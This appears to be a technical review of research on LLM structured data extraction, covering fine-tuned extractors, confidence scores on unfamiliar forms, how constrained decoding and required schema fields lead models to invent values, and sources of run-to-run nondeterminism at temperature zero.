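The high scores on familiar documents overstate how well these extractors work elsewhere, but in these studies the fine-tuned models still beat their untuned versions on new documents. On the Yale sentences, untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.397 for entities, while the fine-tuned versions scored 0.720 and 0.730. On the UT Physicians notes, the untuned model scored 0.256 for entities and 0.091 for relations, compared with 0.840 and 0.793 after fine-tuning.

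The benefit can be larger on outside data. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) fine-tuned eight models to assign codes from the German version of the International Classification of Diseases. On tumour diagnoses from another institution, all eight improved substantially, and by more than on the main test set. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, got 86% of the codes exactly right, and none of the fine-tuned models produced an invalid output. The outside dataset was small and covered a narrow area of medicine, so its diagnoses may have been easier to code.

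Fine-tuning is also cheap enough for small organizations. Li and colleagues needed about 14 gigabytes of graphics memory to train their model, which a single consumer card can provide. In *Low-Resource Fine-Tuning for Multi-Task Structured Information Extraction*, Chih and Hou (2025) tuned a one-billion-parameter model on as few as 100 examples for each of three extraction tasks. It produced valid JSON more often than three untuned models with seven or eight billion parameters. However, a language model wrote all the training and test texts, so the experiment doesn't show how the small model would handle real documents.

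A hospital or company that runs its own model can also keep confidential documents in house. Strick van Linschoten lists this and greater control over the model as advantages of fine-tuning. He also found that testing and tracking models on several services was a lot of work.

The best argument against fine-tuning is that a stronger model with a good prompt might work as well. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, without any worked examples. On the MTSamples notes, it scored 0.602 for entities when it had to mark exactly the right words, but 0.834 when overlapping words were enough. Much of its shortfall therefore came from misjudging where entities start and end. A prompt could explain the rules for that, as Strick van Linschoten's prompt did for numbers. The comparison doesn't show whether prompting would be enough, because GPT-4o is an old model and wasn't given those rules.

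### Confidence on unfamiliar forms

If an extractor gets worse on new documents, its confidence scores should ideally fall as well, so that a person can check the doubtful values. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, tested this with a system that adds confidence scores to an existing extractor. It works in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model that the researchers did not fine-tune, reads an image of a document and fills in the fields.
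2. A smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, receives the image and the values and marks where on the page each value appears. This location is the evidence for the value.
3. A small network estimates the probability that the value is right and, separately, the probability that the location is right.

The network in the third step can use the probabilities of the tokens the locating model writes. Because that model is open, the network can also use the model's internal states, the numbers its layers compute. Harikrishnan and colleagues trained the network on two collections of business documents. They tested it on new documents from those collections and on two unfamiliar kinds of form: notices about large shareholdings and registrations of foreign agents. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct items above incorrect ones.

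| Confidence in | Network uses | Familiar documents | Shareholding notices | Agent registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values, locating model untuned | Token probabilities | 0.730 | 0.451 | 0.690 |
| Values, locating model untuned | Internal states as well | 0.914 | 0.543 | 0.795 |
| Locations, locating model fine-tuned | Token probabilities | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.714 |
| Locations, locating model fine-tuned | Internal states as well | 0.861 | 0.598 | 0.697 |

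On familiar documents, adding the internal states raised the AUROC for values from 0.730 to 0.914. On shareholding notices, it raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.543, which is close to chance. On agent registrations, it improved the ranking of values, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.295 to 0.512. On both unfamiliar forms, it worsened the ranking of the locations marked by the fine-tuned model.

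The internal states still contained the information needed to tell right locations from wrong ones. A simple classifier trained on labels from the new documents could do so with an AUROC of 0.911. A classifier trained on the familiar documents reached only 0.493 on the same internal states, because the pattern it had learned no longer distinguished right from wrong.

Fine-tuning the locating model had a clearer benefit, because a system can't offer reliable evidence if it rarely finds the right place. On shareholding notices, the untuned model found the right place for only 2% of fields, and the fine-tuned one for 59%. This affects how many fields a company could accept without a check by a person:

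| Locating model and minimum confidence | Result for locations | Familiar documents | Shareholding notices | Agent registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 50% | Accepted | 43% | 1% | 25% |
| Fine-tuned, 50% | Accepted | 92% | 77% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned, 50% | Right among those accepted | 90% | 68% | 84% |
| Fine-tuned, 90% | Accepted | 67% | 54% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned, 90% | Right among those accepted | 96% | 67% | 75% |

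With a stricter confidence threshold, the system accepts fewer locations on both familiar and unfamiliar documents. The share of accepted locations that are right rises on familiar documents but falls on both unfamiliar forms. If a company raised the threshold to 90% to be careful with shareholding notices, a third of the locations the system accepted would be wrong.

When Claude Haiku 4.5, which extracted less accurately, replaced Gemini, the confidence scores were still good on familiar documents and poor on the same two unfamiliar forms, so the kind of document mattered more than the extractor. Invented values were too rare in this data for Harikrishnan and colleagues to study.

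Simple text matching can be more robust. On shareholding notices, where values appear verbatim on the page, a program that searched the recognized text for each value found the right place for 69% of fields, ten percentage points more than the fine-tuned model. When the network combined token probabilities with a check of whether the value appears in the marked place, its AUROC for the fine-tuned model's locations was 0.778 on the notices and 0.765 on the registrations, both higher than with internal states.

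The network improved further when Harikrishnan and colleagues labelled about 120 fields of each unfamiliar form and continued training it on them. The AUROC for locations rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on the notices and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the registrations. For this to work, someone has to notice the new kind of document before the system accepts too many wrong values. A detector such as the likelihood ratio described earlier could help, although it is less reliable when the new documents resemble the old ones.

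## Schemas that require a value when the document has none

OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature, launched in August 2024, guarantees that a record follows the developer's schema. Every field is present, and a field with a fixed list of values contains one from the list. But the guarantee covers only the record's form, so if a press release names no province and the schema requires one, the record will still contain a province.

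### How constrained decoding works

The guarantee comes from constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the schema:

1. Software translates the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determine which texts count as valid records. This makes the first request with a new schema slow, as OpenAI's Ted Sanders explains in a comment quoted by Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*.
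2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. The software works out which tokens could come next in a valid record and sets the probability of all others to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and chooses the next token from them. Steps 2 to 4 then repeat until the record is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule for an allowed token s, where Z is the total probability of all allowed tokens:

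`p_C(s) = p(s) / Z`

Suppose a release names no province, and the schema accepts only the names of provinces. The probabilities are invented, and each value is a single token:

| Value | Probability from the model | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|
| not stated | 0.70 | 0 |
| Kabul | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Helmand | 0.12 | 0.40 |

Here Z is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30, and 0.18 / 0.30 gives the 0.60 for Kabul. At a temperature of zero, the model always enters Kabul in the record. The record shows no doubt, and the rescaled probability of 60% makes it look as if the release contained fairly good evidence. Only the original probabilities show that "not stated" was the most likely answer. A low Z could serve as a warning, but Z also drops when the software blocks a harmless difference in formatting.

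Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot make the right answer less likely if the schema allows it and everything else stays the same. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each allowed answer by Z, the total probability of all allowed answers. Z is never more than 1, so the division cannot lower a probability. The chance of a correct record rises from 18% to 60% if the raid did take place in Kabul, but falls from 70% to zero if the right answer is "not stated", because the schema doesn't allow that answer.

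Values that take several tokens can cause a further distortion. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) points out that the software checks only whether the next token breaks the grammar, not how likely the rest of the value is. Suppose the schema lists only Kabul, Helmand and Nimroz, and the model would write "Not stated" as "N" followed by "ot stated". The software allows "N", because Nimroz starts with it, but then blocks everything except "imroz". The 70% that belonged to "Not stated" now goes to Nimroz, even if the model gave that province almost no probability.

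### Required fields and ways to leave them empty

As of August 2026, OpenAI's guide to Structured Outputs tells developers to mark every field as required. It also warns that the model always tries to follow the schema, which can produce hallucinations if the input is unrelated to the schema. The guide suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a particular sentence when the input doesn't fit the task. For mistakes in general, it recommends adjusting the instructions, adding examples or splitting the task into simpler parts.

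An instruction to leave a field empty works only if the schema allows an empty value. A text field can hold an empty string or a sentence such as "no province given", but a number field can't, and neither can a fixed list of provinces. The guide's substitute for an optional field is a nullable one, which must be present but may contain null, the JSON symbol for no value:

`"province": {"type": ["string", "null"], "enum": ["Kabul", "Helmand", null]}`

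Null could still mean that the release names no province, that the model failed to find one, or that the field doesn't apply. A separate status field with values such as "stated", "not stated" and "insufficient information" can make the difference explicit. True-or-false fields have a similar problem. The record of the Argo raid sets `airstrike` to false because the release doesn't mention aircraft, but the value would be the same if the release explicitly ruled out an airstrike. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) avoids this by using 17 three-valued fields, each recording whether a hospital discharge summary documents an event.

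Confusing "unknown" with "no" can cause many errors. *Unknown is not normal* (2026) tested this with clinical risk scores, assuming perfect extraction. With 30% of the values missing, a system that treated them as normal was right in 89.9% of cases, compared with 99.7% for one that asked for them. With half missing, the figures were 82.4% and 99.4%.

The model should be able to reject an unrelated document once instead of choosing null fourteen times. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer can allow this by defining a field that contains either a full record or a short error object, although the outermost level of the schema can't offer that choice. Structured Outputs can also return a separate refusal message, but it is meant for requests the model declines on safety grounds.

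A schema can also require evidence. *BatteryLake* (2026), a system that collects data about battery ageing, requires a verbatim quotation for every value and otherwise records that the source doesn't state the value. A program can check that the quotation appears in the source, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the value.

Tests that give no credit for a blank favour guessing. Two 2026 benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, address this differently. The February *ExtractBench* (2026) counts values invented for empty fields separately from values the model missed. The July *ExtractBench* (2026) gives credit for a correct null and lowers both precision and recall for an invented value.

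### How often models fill empty fields

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested 13 models on questions that had no answer. One set of inputs consisted of social-media posts that showed how many likes and replies a post had received but none of the replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting, in one of three formats:

- a few sentences of prose
- a JSON schema that accepted "insufficient evidence" or null in every field
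- a JSON schema that required a mood from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation

The table shows how often the models made up a reaction, in 40 trials per format (53 for Opus with JSON).

| Model | Prose | Empty values allowed | Values required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
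| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the schema itself causes models to invent values. The results for GPT-5.5 support this strongly, since only the format changed. But most of the open models nearly always made up a reaction when answering in prose too, so the schema explains little of their failure. Haiku, and Opus in most runs, avoided inventing values by breaking the required schema, usually with an explanation in prose. A program that expects JSON would report an error, which is inconvenient but keeps false data out of the database.

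Usman had asked for the schema only in the prompt, so the models could break it. Five of the open models also ran with constrained decoding, which made a refusal in prose impossible. They invented reactions in 98% to 100% of trials when the schema required values, and in 100% when it allowed empty ones. None ever left the mood, themes or quotation empty, but two entered "insufficient evidence" in the field for how controversial the post was, in 12 trials altogether.

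A nullable field therefore isn't enough by itself. It stops the software from ruling out null, but a model that gives null almost no probability will still fill in a value. Allowing "not stated" in the Kabul example would restore its 70%, but these five models apparently gave null very little probability to begin with.

A second set of inputs was 20 customer-support tickets for calls with no transcript. When the transcript was present, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly. When it was missing and the schema required values, GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation. It could write "no quote available" in the text field, but the fixed list of moods had no similar option. The Claude models invented nothing in any format, although Sonnet had made up reactions to most of the social-media posts. Developers therefore can't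 assume that a model that leaves fields empty for one kind of document will do so for another.

Usman also tried instructing the models not to infer the mood, a remedy close to the one in OpenAI's guide. With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, though each model had only ten trials. The inputs in both sets were artificial and contained no answer, so the rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

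Measurements on published papers give lower figures. In *Scaling sensor metadata extraction for exposure health using LLMs*, a model extracted 38 attributes of each sensor and filled in ones the source paper hadn't reported at a median rate of 2.6%, or one in 38. This understates the risk for an empty field, because the 38 include attributes the paper reported. If a paper omitted ten attributes and the model filled in one of them, the rate would be 2.6% of all attributes but 10% of the empty ones.

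Models can miss values more often than they invent them. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* classified the errors that older models made when extracting data for systematic reviews. Missing values made up 67% of GPT-4o's errors on background information and 83% on outcomes, while invented values made up 3% and 5%.

Fine-tuning can teach a model to expect certain fields to have values. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a regularly updated review, describes models fine-tuned on reports of randomized trials. When given reports of other kinds of study, these models invented details that a randomized trial would have contained. This resembles the birthday-party test, but with a real document instead of an absurd one.

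Making a field optional doesn't always stop a model from inventing a value either. *SilentProbe* (2026) gave models a search tool with 20 parameters, of which the task needed three. In every call, two models filled in a parameter whose value they couldn't know, while five others never did. A shorter schema gives models fewer chances to invent values. The average number of parameters filled fell from 5.4 to 3.0 when the tool offered only the three relevant ones.

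### Models trained to return empty values

Developers can also train a model to return null when the document doesn't contain the requested information. NuMind does this with NuExtract, its family of models for structured extraction. *NuExtract 2.0* (Constantin, Cripwell and colleagues, 2025) describes this training and argues that a missing value is better than a wrong one in a database. The largest version had higher precision than recall, so it missed correct values more often than it added wrong ones. The paper attributes this partly to the training with null.

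On NuMind's own benchmark, this version scored nine points higher than GPT-4.1, a general model. The score covers all fields, so it doesn't show how often either model filled a field that should have been empty.

The training may also be why NuExtract 2.0 sometimes returned almost nothing when the schema was complex, the document contained a long list and much of the requested information was missing. In the worst case NuMind found, the schema included six properties that the document didn't give for the items in a list, and the model left out the whole list. NuMind recommends splitting the schema or the document in such cases.

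The current version, NuExtract3, has four billion parameters. According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, it returns null or an empty list when it finds nothing relevant. Like version 2.0, it has a field type for text that the model must copy word for word, which NuMind says reduces hallucinations. But in *NuExtract3*, Constantin, Fradet and colleagues list confidence scores only as a possible feature of the next version, so for now a user gets a value or null with no indication of how close the decision was.

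### Do constraints make the values worse?

Without constrained decoding, language models sometimes produce JSON that a program can't read. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven small models without it on extracting information from clinical notes. When the prompt didn't specify what to extract, Llama 3.1 8B produced readable JSON for only 60% of notes. With prompts for specific information such as medications, this rose to 98%. Constrained decoding can prevent most of the remaining failures, but critics argue that it also makes the values less accurate, even when the document contains the answer.

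The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which found that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a format such as JSON. On one task, joining the last letters of four names, Llama 3 8B was right about 70% of the time in prose but less than 10% of the time in JSON.

Kurt (2024), in *Say What You Mean*, found that the JSON prompt instructed the model to use "the tool" without mentioning JSON or the fields to fill in. When the prompt described the format and included a worked example, the same model got 77% right with constrained decoding and 73% without it.

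Lijin's *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence* raised the issue again in December 2025 with the example of a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas at 0.69 each. With Structured Outputs, GPT-5.2 recorded one unit at 0.32, which was the total price. Without them, it recorded the right quantity and price. But the published code asked the model to explain its reasoning only in the unconstrained version, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

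Lijin's other example is a photo of an elephant sent to a program that reads receipts. The model can point out the mistake if it can answer freely, but not if it has to fill in a receipt. Adding an error option to the schema helps, but Lijin objects that developers would have to foresee every kind of error, and that a prompt that says a lot about errors makes the model report them more often. After criticism from readers, Lijin conceded that constrained decoding doesn't always give bad results and accepted Kurt's objections to the 2024 study.

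Both writers have a commercial interest in the answer. Lijin's company, Boundary, makes BAML, a tool that extracts records from free-form answers. Kurt's company, .txt, makes software for constrained decoding.

Lee and colleagues have since tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt alone asked for the format. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, did slightly better with enforced JSON than in prose.

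The same model did far worse in a test in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026). On hard mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when the prompt asked for JSON. The schema was much longer, with fields for the known values, the approach, each step and a check of the result. Instructions to cover the same points in prose lowered accuracy only to 80.7%. Fan attributes much of the loss to answers that reached the length limit before finishing. When Haiku solved the problem in prose and then converted the solution to JSON, it recovered about 80% of the lost accuracy.

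*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports the most worrying result for extraction. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries with a date, time, duration, guest and topic. When the prompt asked for JSON, every entry was valid and 91.5% were right. With constrained decoding, every entry was still valid, but only 48% were right. Almost all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, and a calendar program would accept them.

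Blocking invalid tokens can't easily explain this drop, because the model was already writing valid entries without constrained decoding. The two runs probably differed in some other way, such as the prompt or the order and spacing of the fields that the decoder allowed. The result is still a good reason to test the values as well as the format after turning on constrained decoding.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format the same and found that constrained decoding consistently matched or improved on the accuracy of unconstrained decoding. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came when the schema also ruled out impossible answers, for instance by requiring exactly eight letters for eight names. Their tasks were mathematics and letter puzzles with simple schemas, so the finding may not apply to long extraction records.

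Much of the lost quality in these studies therefore seems to come from the prompt or from making a model reason while filling in the record. Better prompts help, as does letting the model reason first, but neither helps if the schema excludes the right answer. In Lijin's example, a field accepts only whole numbers. A model that would have written 51.7 can't add the decimal after 51, so the record contains 51, although 52 would be closer. Allowing decimals solves this, but allowing null for a missing province solves that problem only if the model is likely enough to choose null.

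## Identical requests that return different results

A schema fixes which fields a record has, but two requests with the same document, prompt and schema can still return different values for those fields. Much of this variation occurs because the model draws each token at random, but outputs also vary at a temperature of zero, where there is no random draw.

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The company sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got back 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. The most common text appeared 78 times, so two of the 1,000 responses picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

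All the texts began with the same 102 tokens, which ended just before Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City, but they would be different values in a place-of-birth field.

### Rounding and other people's requests

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number, so a small number can vanish when a program adds it to a large one. Thinking Machines Lab gives this example, where 1e20 is a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

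`(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 = 0`

`0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) = 0.1`

In the first line, rounding removes the 0.1 before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. When the company added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

A model's token scores come from very long sums, and the order of the additions can change from one request to the next:

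1. The server collects requests that arrive at about the same time and processes them together, as a batch.
2. The software divides the arithmetic among the processor's cores according to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can work through whole sums. In a small one, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds up the parts.
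3. The new order changes the rounding, which slightly changes the token scores.
4. If two tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one on top.
5. That token becomes part of the input for everything after it, so the rest of the text can change too.

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. A single core adding from left to right gets 1,234, rounds it to 1,230, and repeats this for each remaining 4, so it ends at 1,230. If two cores share the work, one adds the first pair and rounds to 1,230, while the other adds the second pair and gets 8. Their sum is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

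Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can't see or control. Most software for running language models is not batch-invariant, meaning its results depend on batch size.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the order in which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish plays no part in ordinary text generation, although engineers had often blamed this unpredictable order for the differing results. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. The usual computations for generating text contain no step that depends on which core finishes first, so an identical batch would produce identical text.

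In a smaller test that fits this explanation, Atil, Aykent and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without the optimizations that hosted services use, and its output never varied (*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, 2024).

### Which tokens can flip

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a near tie with a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and one more ingredient. If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order. For most tokens, the top two probabilities are much further apart.

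Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much rounding changes token probabilities in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They gave ten exam questions to four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They put each question in batches with 1 to 15 other questions and ran every combination 50 times, recording the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%.

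The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. It grew with batch size but was similar across all four models and four kinds of processor. The scores before the softmax varied about equally at all probabilities, so the softmax causes the uneven variation in the probabilities. The table shows this for two candidate tokens when rounding raises the leading score by 0.1, an amount invented for the example.

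| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 81.6% | 1.6 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 99.91% | 0.01 |

At temperature zero, only a case like the first row can change the output, because a token at 80% remains the most likely after a shift of a point or two. At higher temperatures, a shift in any row can change the output, and Fu and colleagues expect a noticeable effect on the text. But the random draw causes far more variation than the shift does. Two runs disagree 32% of the time when the two candidate tokens are at 80% and 20%, and 30% of the time when they are at 81.6% and 18.4%. The shift matters mainly to a developer who fixes the starting point of the random number generator, called the seed, and expects to get the same draws again.

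These results suggest that a fine-tuned extractor should return the same output more often than its base model, because its more extreme probabilities leave fewer near ties. Atil and colleagues found that fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 more consistent, but they suspect this was because nobody else was using their fine-tuned copy, so no other requests shared its batches. Either way, the extra consistency would not make the records more accurate.

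### Accuracy that changes between runs

Atil and colleagues also measured how this variation affects test results. They ran five models from 2023 and 2024 ten times on each of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. On some sets, a model's accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between its best and worst runs.

They counted how many questions got the same answer in all ten runs, and how many got exactly the same text. These are some of the results with worked examples in the prompt:

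| Model and questions | Median accuracy | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, following directions | 98.8% | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o, accounting | 74.5% | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 69.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B, college mathematics | 54.5% | 25.0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 38.0% | 89.0% | 76.0% |

Much of the variation in text doesn't change the meaning, as with "The answer is a" and "a is the answer", but it can still break a program that expects one particular wording. A schema removes most of this problem because the program reads the values and can ignore spacing.

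The variation in answers is more serious. GPT-4o answered 88 of the 100 college mathematics questions correctly in at least one run, but only 44 in every run. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, answered 75 correctly in at least one run, but only 3 in every run.

Models were generally more consistent on questions they answered more accurately. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception in the table, with the most consistent mathematics answers of the three models but the lowest accuracy. The length of its answers may explain this, since Atil and colleagues found that longer outputs varied more. That makes sense because each additional token is another chance of a near tie.

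The problem isn't limited to these older models. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran Qwen3-235B at temperature zero on two servers with the same type of GPU. When asked about people and facts missing from the documents, the model invented answers to 24.0% of the questions on one server and 21.6% on the other.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab removed the variation by replacing the computations that depend on batch size. The replacements add up the numbers for each request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch.

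This is hardest for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens. The sums can be very long, so the software has to split them to keep all the cores busy. Ordinary software might divide 1,000 items into four parts of 250, but use a different number of parts when the load changes. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts at, say, 256, so it always divides the 1,000 items into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

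With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. They also slow the model down. In a separate test, an eight-billion-parameter model on one GPU took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts with the standard software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with faster attention took 42, about 60% longer than the standard. The company had made little effort to optimize the batch-invariant code. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a widely used program for running open models, has since adopted the approach.

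Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so customers of a hosted service have to rely on the provider. The guarantee also covers only one combination of hardware and software, so upgrading either can change the results.

Joshi and colleagues object to making identical output a goal. They would prefer the frequencies of different outputs, or at least the outputs' meaning, to stay stable. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible texts, they argue, and a single fixed output hides how likely the others were. If two provinces are almost tied, a batch-invariant server at temperature zero will write the same one every time, and the record will not show how close the choice was.

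The objection is a good reason to judge a model on more than one run, but a weaker reason to accept uncontrolled rounding, which depends on server load and so is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty. A developer can also get varied outputs that are reproducible by drawing several records at a higher temperature on a batch-invariant server and saving the seeds.

### Models without a temperature setting

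For many of the strongest hosted models, temperature zero is no longer an option. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature from their requests unless they have set the reasoning effort to "none", and some models don't offer that choice. In November 2026 the official guides gave these rules:

| Model | Can a developer set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
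| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No |

People who run an open model on their own servers can still choose the temperature.

If a program sends a temperature anyway, Anthropic returns an error for some values, which alerts the developer to the problem. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many providers, warns in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that it ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives the same warning for the newer Sonnet. When the service ignores the setting, old code that sets the temperature to zero keeps running, and its owner may still believe that the output is as repeatable as possible.

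Models that don't let users set the temperature may not be running at a low one. In the OpenAI forum discussion *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reports requesting a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano and getting an error message that only the default of 1 is supported. At that temperature, only about half of all pairs of runs would return the same value for the uncertain province in this report's first example.

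OpenAI's guide also tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities when reasoning is on. Without these probabilities, developers can't calculate the confidence scores that depend on them or use the method Fu and colleagues suggest, which finds unstable tokens in a single run instead of repeating the request many times.

### Hidden reasoning

Models that reason before answering add another source of variation. They may write thousands of tokens of intermediate text, much of it hidden from the user, before they begin writing the record. Each of those tokens can change the reasoning that follows.

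Suppose, for illustration, that rounding changes one token in 10,000. A 100-token record would then have a 1% chance of containing at least one change. If 5,000 tokens of reasoning came before it, the chance of a change anywhere in the output would rise to about 40%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought, which affects accuracy.

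Different reasoning can lead to the same answer, since there are many correct ways to work out a date. But when two records conflict, the user often can't tell where the reasoning diverged, because the service doesn't show all of it.

### Changes to the model or its software

The model behind a name can also change. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Joshi and colleagues point out that providers may release a new version under an old name without announcing it. To help users notice changes, OpenAI introduced the system fingerprint, an identifier for the system that produced each answer.

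Running an open model avoids silent replacements, but updates to the software that serves it may still change its answers. Roig tested DeepSeek V3.1 at temperature zero on GPUs from two manufacturers. The model invented answers to 6.4% of the questions about missing information on one manufacturer's GPUs and 14.4% on the other's. The hardware is unlikely to be the cause, because other models showed no such gap. Roig suspects the serving software, which was about two months newer on one manufacturer's GPUs, but did not test this by switching the versions.

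### Ranking the sources

The ranking below applies to two requests sent a minute apart to a hosted reasoning model. The order is a judgement rather than a measurement because it combines separate experiments.

| Rank | Source | What it can change | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sampling | Any value with a serious rival | Temperature zero, where available |
| 2 | Hidden reasoning | The evidence and arguments the model writes before the record | Less reasoning, or none |
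| 3 | Rounding | Near ties, and whatever follows them | Batch-invariant software |
| 4 | Updates | Rarely anything within a minute | A fixed version of the model and its software |

Sampling ranks first because it acts on every uncertain token, while rounding alone changes the output only when two tokens are nearly tied. Hidden reasoning varies because of sampling and rounding, but it is ranked separately because it adds so many more tokens for both to act on. For two requests sent months apart, updates could rank first, in which case repeating a request ten times in one afternoon would give a misleading impression of how well the results will hold up.

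### Is temperature zero the best setting?

Without control over the temperature setting, records are less repeatable but may not be much less accurate. Roig tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 on questions about documents generated from a database, so the right answers were known. Temperature zero gave the highest accuracy in 54 (60%) of 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. For inputs of about 32,000 tokens, the median gap between the best and worst temperatures was about two percentage points.

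Roig concludes that the usual advice to set the temperature to zero is wrong in many cases, and that higher temperatures reduce invented answers for most models. The results support the first conclusion better than the second. Temperature zero had the lowest rate of invented answers in 42 of the 90 combinations, and one of the three higher settings had the lowest rate in the other 48. If temperature made no difference, zero would have the lowest rate in only about a quarter of the combinations. A developer who switched to a particular higher temperature could therefore easily get more invented answers.

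The evidence against temperature zero is stronger for very long inputs, where models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of answers at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the rates were 2.59% and 0.05%. Once a repeated phrase becomes the most likely continuation, a program that always picks the most likely token keeps repeating it, whereas a random draw may break the loop.

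Most models had almost no such failures with 32,000 tokens, which is far longer than a press release. The risk is greater when someone extracts data from a whole archive in one request. A record that never ends is easy to detect, unlike a wrong value in a complete record.

### From one field to a whole record

Small amounts of variation in each field add up. If two runs agree on each field with a probability of 0.98, and the fields vary independently, the chance that they agree on all 14 fields is:

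`0.98^14 ≈ 0.75`

A quarter of the records would therefore differ in at least one field, or about 178 of the 724 press releases in Strick van Linschoten's test. The table shows how this share depends on the reliability of each field and the length of the record.

| Two runs agree on each field | Agree on all 14 fields | Agree on all 40 fields |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 13% |
| 98% | 75% | 45% |
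| 99% | 87% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% |

Fields are seldom independent, since a changed event type tends to change the counts that follow it. Changes that occur together affect fewer records. With 14 fields that each match 98% of the time, the share of identical records could be as high as 98%, if all the changes fell in the same records, or as low as 72%, if every change fell in a different one. The estimate of 75% is close to the worst case.

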